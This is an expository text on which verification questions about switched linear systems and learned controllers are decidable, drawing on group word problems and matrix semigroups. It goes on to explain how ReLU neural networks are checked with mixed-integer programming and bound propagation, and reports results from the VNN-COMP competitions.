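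The full system has two such blocks and six state variables. Let W be the matrix of the word w. The first block starts with the numbers for W⁻¹ and the second with those for the identity, and the switching matrices come from Mikhailova's generating pairs. Let p be the sum of z² over the two blocks. Then p is never negative, and it reaches zero only if a switching sequence turns both blocks into the identity. The sequence must multiply the first block by W and the second by the identity, which is possible exactly when w = 1 in G.

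So p stays positive under every switching sequence if and only if w is *not* the identity in G. This translates the Novikov–Boone theorem directly into a safety question about a linear system with six variables, and no algorithm can answer that question for every starting state. Breuillard and Kocharyan use a group with five generators and 12 relators, which gives 17 generating matrices, or 34 with their inverses.

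They also prove that, for states with at least nine variables, no algorithm decides whether a product other than the identity leaves a given state unchanged. Carvalho (2026), in *The Post Correspondence Problem for free groups is undecidable*, lowers this minimum from nine variables to four, starting from a different undecidable problem.

### Smaller matrices and bounded products

Markov proved the first undecidability result for matrices in 1947, before the theorem of Novikov and Boone. He showed that membership is undecidable for products of 6 × 6 integer matrices. *Recent advances in algorithmic problems for semigroups* (Dong, 2023) describes this as the first undecidability result from outside logic and the theory of computing. In 1970 Michael Paterson proved that no algorithm can decide whether some product of given 3 × 3 integer matrices is the zero matrix. For a switched system, this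 means that no algorithm can decide whether some switching sequence brings every state to zero.

These proofs use the Post correspondence problem. Each of finitely many dominoes carries one word on top and one below, and the problem is whether one can lay them in a row, with repetitions, so that top and bottom spell the same word. Paterson reads the words as numbers. With the digits 1 and 2 in base 3, the domino with 12 on top and 1 below has the code on the left, and the domino with 2 on top and 22 below has the one in the middle:

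```
9 0 0     3 0 0     27  0 0
0 3 0  ×  0 9 0  =   0 27 0
5 1 1     2 8 1     17 17 1
```

The bottom row of the product contains 17 twice, because top and bottom both spell 122, which is 17 in base 3.

Unlike Mikhailova's matrices, Paterson's have no inverses with integer entries. Ko and colleagues prove that no code for pairs of words exists in 3 × 3 integer matrices of determinant 1, and they consider this strong evidence that the problems are decidable for these matrices. The membership problem for them was still open in May 2026, according to *Probing Structural Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models with Algebraic Trapdoors* (2026).

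Control engineers often care more about whether the state can grow without limit than about reaching a particular matrix. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, prove that no algorithm decides this for two matrices with rational entries. They start from probabilistic automata, which move at random among finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the letter they read. No algorithm decides whether some word leads such an automaton to an accepting state with probability greater than a given threshold λ.

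Blondel and Tsitsiklis take the automaton's matrices and add one that restarts the automaton from its accepting states and multiplies the state by 1/λ. If λ is 0.5 and the automaton accepts some word with probability 0.6, then reading the word and restarting multiplies the state by 1.2, and repeating this makes the state grow without bound. If no word is accepted with probability above λ, all products of the matrices stay below a fixed bound. A standard construction then replaces the list of matrices with two larger ones. For integer matrices, it is decidable whether all products stay bounded, because a bounded set of integer matrices is finite.

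The joint spectral radius of a set of matrices is the largest long-run growth factor per step that switching can produce. By the same proof, no algorithm decides whether it is at most 1. But an algorithm can approximate it to any desired accuracy, so only the case where it equals 1 is difficult. If it is less than 1, there is some length t for which every product of t matrices from the set has norm less than 1. Finding such a t proves that the state shrinks to zero under every switching sequence.

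Testing only periodic switching sequences is not enough to show that a switched system is stable. Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov prove in *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable* that there are two 2 × 2 matrices for which every periodic sequence brings the state to zero but some non-periodic sequence does not.

### All switching sequences or one learned rule

The undecidable questions so far are about all switching sequences, and therefore about every controller that could choose among the matrices. A learned controller is one rule for choosing the next matrix. If the system is safe under every sequence, it is safe with the learned controller, and nobody needs to examine the network. But if some sequence reaches an unsafe state, the learned controller may never produce that sequence. For example, the car hits the wall if it coasts forever, but not if the controller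 brakes early enough.

For this reason, Mikhailova's construction does not show that checking a *given* rule is undecidable. For example, if a trained controller applies the same matrix in every state, it is decidable whether the controller takes one given state to another, even though it may be undecidable whether any sequence of the available matrices does so.

Other simple rules do lead to undecidability. Blondel and Tsitsiklis consider a system that applies one matrix if a weighted sum of the state variables is at least zero and another if it is negative. A single artificial neuron can make this choice. No algorithm can decide, for every system of this form, whether the state stays bounded from every starting point.

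Their proof adds two variables, v and y, to a system with two matrices. At each step v shrinks to a quarter of its value, and y becomes y/2 − v/4 if y is at least zero and y/2 + v/4 if it is negative. The sign of y determines which matrix acts on the other variables. The starting value of y then works like a binary number whose digits select the matrices, one digit per step. Every switching sequence arises from some starting value, so a statement about one rule and all starting states becomes a statement about all sequences. The argument requires y to have unlimited precision.

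The opposite question is whether a suitable controller exists. Blondel and Tsitsiklis open another paper, *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control* (2000), by asking whether some product of two given matrices, with repetitions allowed, is stable, meaning that applying it repeatedly makes every state converge to zero. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of matrices. If the product may have at most T factors, one can check every possible product, but the number of products grows exponentially with T.

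### Systems in which membership is decidable

In 1986, Ravindran Kannan and Richard Lipton found a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether some power of a single matrix equals a target matrix, and whether some power takes one given state to another (Potapov and Semukhin, 2016, *Decidability of the Membership Problem for 2 × 2 integer matrices*). Deciding whether a state can reach a half-space, such as the states with p ≤ 0, is harder. Even for a single matrix, this was a longstanding open problem in 2019, according to Colcombet, Ouaknine and colleagues (2019, *On Reachability Problems for Low-Dimensional Matrix Semigroups*).

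Membership is also decidable for matrices that commute. Their order doesn't matter, so a product depends only on how often each matrix occurs. In the simplest case, each matrix adds a fixed list of integers to the state, and deciding membership means solving a system of linear equations in these counts. Dong explains that this takes polynomial time if the given matrices include their inverses, since the counts may then be negative. Without the inverses, the problem is NP-complete, meaning NP-hard and in NP.

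For 2 × 2 integer matrices of determinant 1, one can translate the problem back into words. Dong gives the example of deciding whether a is a product of the words aab and b⁻¹a⁻¹. One builds a finite automaton that accepts all sequences of these two words. Wherever it can read a letter followed by its inverse, one adds a shortcut that skips both. This process ends because the number of states is fixed. The automaton then accepts a, because aab followed by b⁻¹a⁻¹ cancels to a. If the list includes the inverse of each matrix, membership takes polynomial time to decide, and without the inverses it is NP-complete.

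Potapov and Semukhin extend the method to all 2 × 2 integer matrices with a nonzero determinant. Determinants multiply, so if the target has determinant 12, at most three of its factors can have a determinant other than 1 or −1. This leaves finitely many arrangements of those factors, and an algorithm can check each one.

A group is polycyclic if one can build it from the trivial group in finitely many steps, each adding one generator whose conjugation maps the group built so far onto itself. Dong cites a 1968 proof by Kopytov that subgroup membership is decidable in polycyclic groups. If products can use the subgroup's generators but not their inverses, membership is undecidable even in some nilpotent groups, a more restricted class.

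The car's two matrices belong to a polycyclic group, the Heisenberg group, which consists of the 3 × 3 matrices with ones on the diagonal and zeros below it. Colcombet and colleagues show that for such matrices membership is decidable even without inverses, and that it is also decidable whether some switching sequence takes a given state into a given half-space. An algorithm can therefore decide whether some sequence of coasting and braking takes the car from a given state to p ≤ 0. Membership is easy to decide for these two matrices because the middle entry of the top row equals the number of steps. If that entry is 12 in the target matrix, only the 2¹² = 4096 sequences of 12 steps can produce it.

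### Polynomial invariants of affine programs

An affine program updates its variables by assignments such as x := 3x − 2y + 7 and chooses freely between branches, without testing any condition. A switched linear system is an example. If all assignments in a program with a learned controller are affine, the program can be turned into an affine program by allowing every choice the controller might make. Any property that holds in all runs of the affine program also holds when the controller makes the choices.

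Whether an affine program can reach a given state is undecidable, because membership in a matrix semigroup is undecidable. *Polynomial Invariants for Affine Programs* (Hrushovski, Ouaknine and colleagues, 2018) nevertheless gives an algorithm that finds all polynomial equations that hold in every reachable state. Together these equations form the strongest polynomial invariant. They define the smallest set that contains every reachable state and can be described by polynomial equations.

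Linear equations show how this is possible. With two variables, the smallest set that contains the reachable states and can be described by linear equations is a point, a line or the whole plane. To find it, one starts from the initial state and applies each assignment to the points found so far. If a result lies outside the current set, one enlarges the set to include it. The set can grow at most twice, from a point to a line and from a line to the plane. Once no assignment leads out of the set, it contains every reachable state, although we may still not know which of its points are reachable. Michael Karr published an algorithm for linear equations in 1976.

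For polynomials up to a fixed degree, one can treat products such as x², xy and y² as additional variables, as Breuillard and Kocharyan do. The difficulty was finding the equations of every degree. Hrushovski and colleagues do this by computing the smallest set of matrices that contains all products and can be described by polynomial equations. They start with the invertible matrices, for which an algorithm already existed, and then handle those of lower rank.

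One of their examples is a loop that starts with x = 3 and y = 2. As long as 2y − x ≥ −2, it replaces x with 10x − 8y and y with 6x − 4y, using the old values in both. Ignoring the loop condition, the algorithm finds the equation

x − y = (3x − 4y)²,

written here in a shorter form. Let s = 3x − 4y. Then x = 4s² − s and y = 3s² − s, so 2y − x = 2s² − s, which is never less than −1/8. The condition therefore always holds, and the loop never ends.

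The invariant contains more states than the program can reach, and this loss of detail makes it computable. For example, every polynomial equation that holds for all 2 × 2 integer matrices of determinant 1 also holds for all 2 × 2 real matrices of determinant 1. Similarly, if G has at least two generators and at least one relator that does not cancel to the empty word, the strongest invariant of the products of Mikhailova's matrices only requires zeros outside the two blocks and determinant 1 in each block. This invariant is the same whether or not the word problem of G is decidable. The matrix of (w, 1) satisfies it for every word w, so a verifier that uses only this invariant must return "unknown" for all these targets.

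## Groups whose word problem can be solved, and finite controllers as elements of them

Mathematicians have solved the word problem for many large classes of groups, most often by rewriting words, shortening them or mapping the group to finite groups. Some of these groups contain elements that work like digital circuits or small machines with memory. An algorithm can compare two such controllers by solving a word problem, although it may be slow.

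### Rewriting to a normal form

In the group ⟨a, b | ab = ba⟩, we can move every a and a⁻¹ to the left of every b and b⁻¹ and then cancel. Four rules sort the letters: ba → ab, ba⁻¹ → a⁻¹b, b⁻¹a → ab⁻¹ and b⁻¹a⁻¹ → a⁻¹b⁻¹. Four more delete a letter and its inverse when they are adjacent. For example, baab⁻¹a becomes abab⁻¹a, then aabb⁻¹a, and finally aaa. The process always stops, because every rule either shortens the word or brings it closer to the sorted order. The result is the word's normal form, aᵐbⁿ, where m and n may be negative. Two words are equal in the group exactly when they have the same normal form.

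A set of rules is complete if rewriting always stops and any two ways of rewriting a word can be continued to the same result. Every word then has exactly one normal form, so a finite complete set of rules solves the word problem. Ceitin's monoid has an undecidable word problem, so it has no such set.

The Knuth–Bendix procedure tries to make a set of rules complete. It looks for words in which two rules overlap, and if the two results don't rewrite to the same word, it adds a rule that connects them. This may go on forever even when the word problem is decidable. Pestov gives an example with two rules, aba → aa and baa → aab, in *The monoid ⟨a, b | aba ⇔ aa, baa ⇔ aab⟩ has no finite complete presentation*. The rules overlap in the word baaba. Rewriting its first three letters gives aabba, where no rule applies. Rewriting its last three gives baaa, then aaba, then aaa. The procedure therefore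 adds the rule aabba → aaa. This rule also overlaps with baa → aab, which leads to aabbba → aaa, and so on without end. Pestov proves that no finite set of rules for this monoid is complete, even if it uses other letters. But the added rules follow a simple pattern, so a program can apply all of them and decide the word problem.

### Dehn's algorithm

As *The B. B. Newman Spelling Theorem* (2020) recounts, Dehn used geometry to prove in 1911 that the word problem is decidable for the groups of surfaces. In 1912 he presented an algebraic method, which mathematicians now call Dehn's algorithm, for closed orientable surfaces with at least two holes. The group of the surface with two holes is

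⟨a, b, c, d | aba⁻¹b⁻¹cdc⁻¹d⁻¹⟩.

Dehn showed that every non-empty word that equals the identity and has no letter next to its inverse contains more than half of the relator or its inverse, read in a circle from any starting point. Since the relator has eight letters, one looks for five of them in a row and replaces them with the inverse of the other three. For example, aba⁻¹b⁻¹c becomes dcd⁻¹.

The first five letters of the word aba⁻¹b⁻¹cbab⁻¹a⁻¹ are part of the relator, and replacing them gives dcd⁻¹bab⁻¹a⁻¹. The longest piece of the relator or its inverse in this new word is bab⁻¹a⁻¹, which is only half the relator's length, so the algorithm stops. The remaining word is not empty, so neither it nor the original word equals the identity. Each replacement shortens the word, so a word of n letters needs at most n replacements.

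A presentation for which this method works is called a Dehn presentation, and the groups that have one are the hyperbolic groups. The group ⟨a, b | ab = ba⟩ is not hyperbolic, and *An Introduction to Geometric Group Theory* (2024) sets the proof as an exercise. With a and b as generators, the word aⁿbⁿa⁻ⁿb⁻ⁿ equals the identity for every n, but the method cannot shorten it if n is larger than the length of every relator. Any piece of a relator in this word then contains at most one change of letter, as in aⁱbʲ. No shorter word equals aⁱbʲ, so the piece cannot be more than half of a relator. One would have to lengthen or rearrange the word before shortening it. *On a generalization of Dehn's algorithm* (2007) allows extra letters that are not generators, and the method then works for this group and many others.

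A group defined by a fixed number of randomly chosen relators is hyperbolic with overwhelming probability, according to *Embedding hyperbolic groups into finitely presented infinite simple groups* (2023). A typical presentation therefore has an easy word problem, and Novikov and Boone had to construct their undecidable examples with care. We can infer little from this about learned controllers, because training does not pick them at random.

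### Telling elements apart in finite groups

A group is residually finite if, for every element other than the identity, some product-preserving map to a finite group does not send that element to the identity. The group ⟨a, b | ab = ba⟩ has this property. For example, to show that a⁶ is not the identity, we can map a to a quarter turn of a square and b to no turn. These commute, so the relation holds, and six quarter turns leave the square upside down. Mapping a to a third of a turn would not work, because six of those make two full turns, which is the identity.

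J. C. C. McKinsey used this property to solve the word problem for every finitely presented residually finite group. One program searches for a derivation of w = 1 from the relators. A second goes through all finite groups and all ways of assigning their elements to the generators, searching for an assignment that satisfies every relator but gives w a value other than the identity. Such an assignment exists whenever w is not the identity in the original group, so one of the two programs is certain to stop.

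The list of relators must be finite, or the second program could never finish checking an assignment. *Computability of finite quotients of finitely generated groups* (2020) notes that residually finite groups with infinitely many relators can have an undecidable word problem.

McKinsey's theorem implies that the groups of Novikov and Boone are not residually finite. *Algorithmically complex residually finite groups* (Kharlampovich, Myasnikov and Sapir, 2012) explains why the known constructions fail to be residually finite even for very simple machines. Suppose a machine halts on a row of n a's if n is at least 1, and runs forever on an empty row. The corresponding group contains words w(n), built from copies of aⁿ, such that w(n) = 1 exactly when the machine halts. In any finite quotient of the group, aˢ is the identity for some s ≥ 1, so w(0) has the same value as w(s), which is the identity.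 Since w(0) is not the identity in the group itself but becomes the identity in every finite quotient, the group is not residually finite.

McKinsey's method can be extremely slow. Kharlampovich and colleagues prove that, for every computable function f, there is a finitely presented residually finite group in which confirming equality and confirming inequality both take at least f(n) steps for words of length n. In other groups, the word problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but the smallest finite groups needed to distinguish words are larger than f(n). By contrast, the word problem for groups of matrices over a field can always be solved in polynomial time.

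A different search for inequalities works in simple groups, which become trivial when any non-identity element is set equal to the identity. To show that w is not the identity, one adds w as a relator and tries to derive that all generators equal the identity. Belk, Bleak and colleagues (2023), in *Progress around the Boone-Higman Conjecture*, compare this with a proof by contradiction. The relators correspond to axioms, and a simple group to a complete system of axioms, in which every further axiom leads to a contradiction. Boone and Higman conjectured in the 1970s that every finitely generated group with a solvable word problem is a subgroup of some finitely presented simple group.

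### Boolean circuits in a Thompson–Higman group

One of the first infinite groups known to be both simple and finitely presented was Richard Thompson's group V, whose elements act on strings of 0s and 1s. Each element is a finite table that replaces the beginning of a string with another beginning. For example, the table

0 → 00, 10 → 01, 11 → 1

turns 1011 into 0111. Every long enough string begins with exactly one entry on the left and exactly one on the right, so reading the table backwards gives the inverse. Higman generalised the construction to larger alphabets. Birget, in *Circuits, coNP-completeness, and the groups of Richard Thompson*, uses the version with the letters 0, 1 and #, where # marks the end of a string.

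An AND gate has no inverse, since the inputs 00, 01 and 10 all produce 0. Birget keeps the inputs and writes the result in front of them. If the string begins with 0 followed by the inputs x₁ and x₂, the group element replaces that 0 with the value of "x₁ and x₂". If it begins with 1, the element replaces the 1 with the opposite value. For example, a car should brake if an obstacle is near (x₁) and the car is moving (x₂). The element for this rule swaps the prefixes 011 and 111 and leaves the other six three-bit prefixes unchanged, so the element is its own inverse.

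Other elements negate a bit, copy it, or swap two neighbouring bits. Together they can simulate any circuit C. The resulting element maps a string 0x to one or more 0s, followed by C's output on x and then x itself. Birget shows how to compute a word for this element in polynomial time.

Two circuits with the same inputs and outputs agree exactly when their elements do the same to all strings that begin with 0. Even then, the elements may differ on strings that begin with 1, so they need not be equal. Birget therefore takes the product g of one element with the inverse of the other and checks whether g leaves every string that begins with 0 unchanged. This holds exactly when g commutes with every element h that changes only such strings. Finitely many of these h generate all the others, so it is enough to check whether ghg⁻¹h⁻¹ is the identity for each generator h. The number of checks doesn't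 depend on the circuits.

Swapping two neighbouring bits far along a string still takes an exponentially long word in the group's generators. Birget shortens these words by using an HNN extension to add a single letter that moves distant bits to the front. The resulting group is finitely presented, and its word problem is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a certificate that one can check in polynomial time. When the problem is whether two circuits are equivalent, the certificate is an input on which they differ.

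In this group, inequality therefore has short certificates. Equality also has certificates, as in every finitely presented group, but they can be very long. If their length were always polynomial, the word problem would be in NP, and NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

### Transducers as group elements

Unlike a circuit, a letter-to-letter transducer has memory, though only a finite amount. It reads a string one letter at a time, and its current state and the letter it reads determine the letter it writes and its next state. Any controller with finitely many observations, actions and memory states can be described as such a transducer.

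A transducer is invertible if, in every state, different input letters produce different output letters. Starting the transducer in a given state then defines a reversible transformation of strings. The transformations for all the states generate a group, called an automaton group. A word in this group is a sequence of states and describes several copies of the transducer in series, where each copy reads the output of the one before it.

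The standard example has two states. In state q, if it reads 1, it writes 0 and stays in q. If it reads 0, it writes 1 and moves to a second state, which copies the remaining digits. Starting in q, it turns 000 into 100, 100 into 010, and 010 into 110. These are the binary numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 with the lowest digit first, so q adds 1, and the group it generates is a copy of the integers.

The word problem of every automaton group is decidable. A series of n copies of a transducer with m states has at most mⁿ combinations of states. If the series changes some string, it changes one with at most mⁿ letters, by the same argument that bounds the search for a word on which two finite automata differ. An algorithm therefore needs to try only finitely many strings. It can process each string letter by letter and store only the current combination. With 10 states and 20 copies there are 10²⁰ combinations,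 but each takes 20 digits to write down. This small memory requirement puts the word problem in PSPACE.

Wächter and Weiß (2019), in *An Automaton Group with PSPACE-Complete Word Problem*, construct a single transducer whose group has a PSPACE-complete word problem, so the word problem for such groups is PSPACE-hard in general. The input string is a supposed record of a Turing machine's run on a tape of limited length, and parts of the state sequence check individual places in the record. To combine the checks, they use the fact that g⁻¹h⁻¹gh is the identity whenever g or h is. They nest such products to build a sequence that changes a string only if every check succeeds.

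The word problem can be hard even when memory is very limited. A transducer is finitary if, after a fixed number of letters, it always reaches a state that copies the rest of the string. The groups of finitary transducers are exactly the finite groups. The word problem for a fixed finite group is easy, since products can be looked up in its multiplication table. But a small transducer can describe a finite group whose table is far too large to write down. Kotowsky and Wächter (2024), in *The Word Problem for Finitary Automaton Groups*, prove that the problem is coNP-complete when the transducer is part of the input, even with a two-letter alphabet. They translate a logical formula into a transducer and a state sequence that changes some string exactly when some assignment of truth values makes the formula true.

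Some other questions about automaton groups are undecidable. One is whether connecting one or more copies of a given element in series can leave every input unchanged. Kotowsky and Wächter mention an automaton group in which no algorithm can decide this for every element. Each copy has finite memory, but there is no limit on the number of copies.

### Which controllers the encodings cover

Birget's encoding covers every Boolean circuit, invertible or not, because the group element keeps the inputs. It therefore covers controllers with no memory and a fixed number of input and output bits, including feed-forward neural networks that compute with fixed-precision numbers. Automaton groups directly cover finite-state controllers that write one letter for each letter they read, use the same alphabet for observations and actions, and never give two observations the same action in the same state.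 Finite-precision recurrent networks have finitely many states but need not meet the last condition.

Few useful controllers meet this condition. A controller that brakes a car at both 5 and 6 metres from an obstacle fails it, because the action doesn't reveal which distance the controller observed. But Birget's trick of keeping the input works for transducers too. If the k possible actions are numbered from 0 to k − 1, each letter can be a pair (o, s) of an observation o and a number s in the same range. The new transducer leaves o unchanged, adds the number of the controller's action to s, and subtracts k if the sum reaches k. The state and the pair it writes determine the pair it has read, so the transducer is invertible. Two controllers behave alike on all sequences of observations exactly when their transducers define the same group element.

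Comparing two controllers in this way is a word problem for a word of length two, one transformation followed by the inverse of the other. If controllers with m and n states differ, they do so within mn observations, so the check takes polynomial time. PSPACE-hardness arises only for long series of transducers. The trick does not turn a series of controllers into a matching series of transducers, because two of the new transducers in a row add up their actions instead of passing the first controller's action to the second as an observation.

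One can treat controllers in series without requiring inverses by using the monoid of transformations instead of a group. Wächter and Weiß point out that the word problem is still in PSPACE. It is therefore decidable for these controllers whether or not they are invertible, whereas encoding Turing machines in groups with finitely many relators depended on handling inverses correctly.

Neither encoding covers controllers that use unlimited memory or exact real arithmetic. Both describe only the controller, so including the car and the wall would also require describing their motion by a circuit or a transducer.

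### The Boone–Rogers theorem

McKinsey's method takes the presentation as an input, so a single program works for all finitely presented residually finite groups. Another program works for all hyperbolic groups, and another for all finitely presented simple groups. A natural question is whether such methods can be combined into one program for every finitely presented group with solvable word problem.

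*On a Problem of J.H.C. Whitehead and a Problem of Alonzo Church* (Boone and Rogers, 1966) showed that no single partial algorithm solves the word problem for every finitely presented group in which it is solvable. Such an algorithm would take a finite presentation and a word, and decide whether the word is the identity in the group. It is called partial because it may run forever when the group's word problem is unsolvable. Every such algorithm fails for some group whose word problem a different algorithm solves.

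The search for derivations confirms every true equality in every finitely presented group, so the only obstacle is proving inequality. Any program that searches for proofs of inequality and never makes a mistake will miss some true inequality in some finitely presented group with a solvable word problem. Otherwise, running it alongside the search for derivations would give the algorithm that Boone and Rogers ruled out.

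Belk and colleagues show that no finitely presented simple group contains every finitely presented group with a solvable word problem. If such a group S existed, one could prove that a word w is not the identity in a finitely presented group G with a solvable word problem by searching for a map from G to S that respects products and sends w to a non-identity element. One could check each candidate by solving the word problem in S. Müller-Stach mentions that a finitely presented group containing all these groups exists, but its word problem is undecidable.

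By analogy with Boone and Rogers's theorem, there may be no single tool for all verifiable systems, even if each system has a method that settles every question about it. Boone and Rogers proved their theorem for groups, not for controllers. The analogy also requires infinitely many questions about each system, such as whether the system is safe from each of its starting states.

A similar statement holds for controllers with unlimited memory. A controller could keep a car still while simulating a machine M, and drive it into the wall if M halts. For a fixed M, whether the car hits the wall doesn't depend on its starting position, so a program that always gives the same answer can be correct. But a program that gave the correct answer for every M would solve the halting problem. The analogy fails for circuits and finite-state transducers, since one program can decide whether any two of them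 are equivalent.

A single tool can also become possible when it is given more information about each system. By the Adian–Rabin theorem, no algorithm can decide from a finite presentation alone whether a group is free. *Remarks and problems about algorithmic descriptions of groups* (Rauzy, 2021) cites a result of Groves and Wilton that whether a group is free becomes decidable if the input also includes an algorithm for the group's word problem. Similarly, a verifier may be able to handle more controllers if their designers supply a proof or a method of analysis with each one.

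## Controllers without memory

A feed-forward network computes each output from the current observation alone. If the network consists of linear maps and the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and its weights are rational numbers, an algorithm can always decide whether it meets a specification made of linear inequalities. Because the word problem for Novikov and Boone's groups is undecidable, no computable translation can turn it into questions of this kind.

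Treating circuits as group elements covered only networks that compute with a fixed number of bits. The result for ReLU networks also holds for exact real numbers. Even a short interval contains infinitely many real numbers, so the algorithm cannot try all inputs.

### From a network to linear inequalities

Each unit of the network computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs y = max(0, z). Bollig writes this as two cases: either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. The unit is inactive in the first case and active in the second. Once we fix which units are active, each unit computes a linear function, and so does the whole network.

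To look for a violation, we take each pattern of active and inactive units and write down linear inequalities requiring that the units follow the pattern, the input is allowed, and the output violates the specification. Linear programming decides whether these inequalities have a solution. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so the search ends. If no pattern gives a solution, the specification holds for every allowed input.

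Solvers rarely list the patterns one by one. They can give each unit an extra variable d, which must be 0 or 1. If z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities describe the unit:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·d
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

If d = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If d = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be integers and the others can be any real numbers.

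A solver first lets every d take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If this easier problem has no solution, there is no violation. Otherwise the solver picks a unit, examines d = 0 and d = 1 separately, and continues in the same way. Whenever a relaxed problem has no solution, the solver can discard all the patterns it covers.

To compare the controller with a reference network, we encode both networks with the same input variables and look for an input on which their outputs differ by more than the tolerance. The crude car's envelope is also easy to encode. With T = 0.5, a violation is a position p > 0 for which the network's velocity v satisfies p + 0.5v ≤ 0.

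The braking car needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is not linear in v. Bollig recalls Alfred Tarski's theorem that real arithmetic remains decidable when formulas may multiply variables. A later algorithm, much faster than Tarski's, still takes doubly exponential time. Some questions, such as whether a network can produce *every* output, need more than a search for a bad input. Bollig shows that these are also decidable for ReLU networks, using finite automata that read the binary digits of real numbers and add them with a carry.

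### An example with three units

Let the specification be that the output equals x for every x between −1 and 1. The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) meets it exactly, since the first unit supplies the positive values and the second the negative ones. Now add a third unit, which training might have left behind:

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 0.9)

There are eight patterns for three units, and three of them cover all inputs except x = 0.

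| Inputs | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | ReLU(x − 0.9) | g(x) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x < 0 | inactive | active | inactive | x | 0 |
| 0 < x ≤ 0.9 | active | inactive | inactive | x | 0 |
| 0.9 < x ≤ 1 | active | inactive | active | 2x − 0.9 | x − 0.9 |

At x = 0 all three units are inactive and g is 0, as it should be. The other four patterns have no solution, because each would require x to be both positive and negative, or both above 0.9 and at most 0.

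The largest error is 0.1, at x = 1. The network therefore meets the specification with a tolerance of 0.1, but with a tolerance of 0.05 it fails exactly when x is above 0.95. These inputs make up 2.5 per cent of the interval, so twenty random tests would miss all of them about 60 per cent of the time. A solver returns a counterexample such as x = 1, and running the network confirms it by giving g(1) = 1.1.

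### The cost of an exact answer

Finding a violation is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because the pattern of active units is a certificate that linear programming can check in polynomial time. Agarwal credits the NP-completeness proof to Katz and colleagues, who published it in 2017.

Bollig's notes show why the problem is hard by translating logical formulas into networks. Take the clause "X₁ or X₂ or X₃" and write 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

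1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

is 0 if all three variables are false and 1 otherwise. For a negated variable, one replaces x with 1 − x. The network adds up these values for all the clauses, so with k clauses its output is k exactly when every clause is true. The inputs could also be fractions, so the network has a further output for each variable,

ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5,

which is zero only if x is 0 or 1. An input that makes all these outputs zero and the sum equal to k exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so finding a violation is NP-hard.

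Proving that a specification holds everywhere is coNP-complete. If the network has no ReLU units, there is only one activation pattern, and linear programming can check the specification in polynomial time.

ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has been a standard test for verifiers since 2017. Each network has only 300 ReLU units, but that allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns. A computer that checked a billion billion patterns per second would need more than 10⁶⁴ years to finish, so a practical verifier has to avoid checking most of them.

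### Bounds and splitting

The best tools combine the branch-and-bound search with a quick estimate of a network's output. In the example, let e(x) = g(x) − x be the error, and suppose we want to prove that it is at most 0.1.

The crudest estimate bounds each term separately. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most 1, ReLU(−x) is at least 0, ReLU(x − 0.9) is at most 0.1 and x is at least −1. The error is therefore at most 1 − 0 + 0.1 + 1 = 2.1. This bound is far too high because no single x puts every term at its limit.

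Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on x by enclosing it between straight lines:

- ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5(x + 1)
- ReLU(−x) ≥ −ax, for any slope a between 0 and 1
- ReLU(x − 0.9) ≤ 0.05(x + 1)

Together these give e(x) ≤ 0.55 + (a − 0.45)x. With a = 0 the bound is 1, and with a = 0.45 it falls to 0.55. The tool α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically and runs these calculations on graphics processors, which can handle many subproblems at once.

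A bound of 0.55 does not prove that the error is at most 0.1, so the tool splits the input range, for instance at x = 0. On the left half, every unit is either always active or always inactive, and the error is exactly 0. On the right half, only the third unit can still switch. Its output there, ReLU(x − 0.9), is at most 0.1x, so the error is at most 0.1 and the proof is complete after one split. For a tolerance of 0.05, the bound on the right half is inconclusive, but trying x = 1 produces a counterexample.

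A tool can split the range of an input, as here, or split on whether a unit is active. Splitting input ranges works well for controllers with few inputs, but networks that read images have thousands. Splitting on units always terminates, because once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, only a linear program remains.

### What current tools can settle

Developers of such tools compare them every year in a competition, VNN-COMP. Each competition problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 sets with 3,373 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*,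 2026).

α,β-CROWN won in 2026. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A deliberately simple tool, which searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits, settled 46 per cent. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the sets.

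| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet (image classification) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
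| VGGNet16 (image classification) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

The two sets from aviation are closest to this section's question. The original ACAS Xu proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them. LinearizeNN compares a neural network that controls taxiing with several linear models that approximate it, each in its own region. The tools had to decide whether the network stays within a given margin of these models. It did in 59 cases and did not in one.

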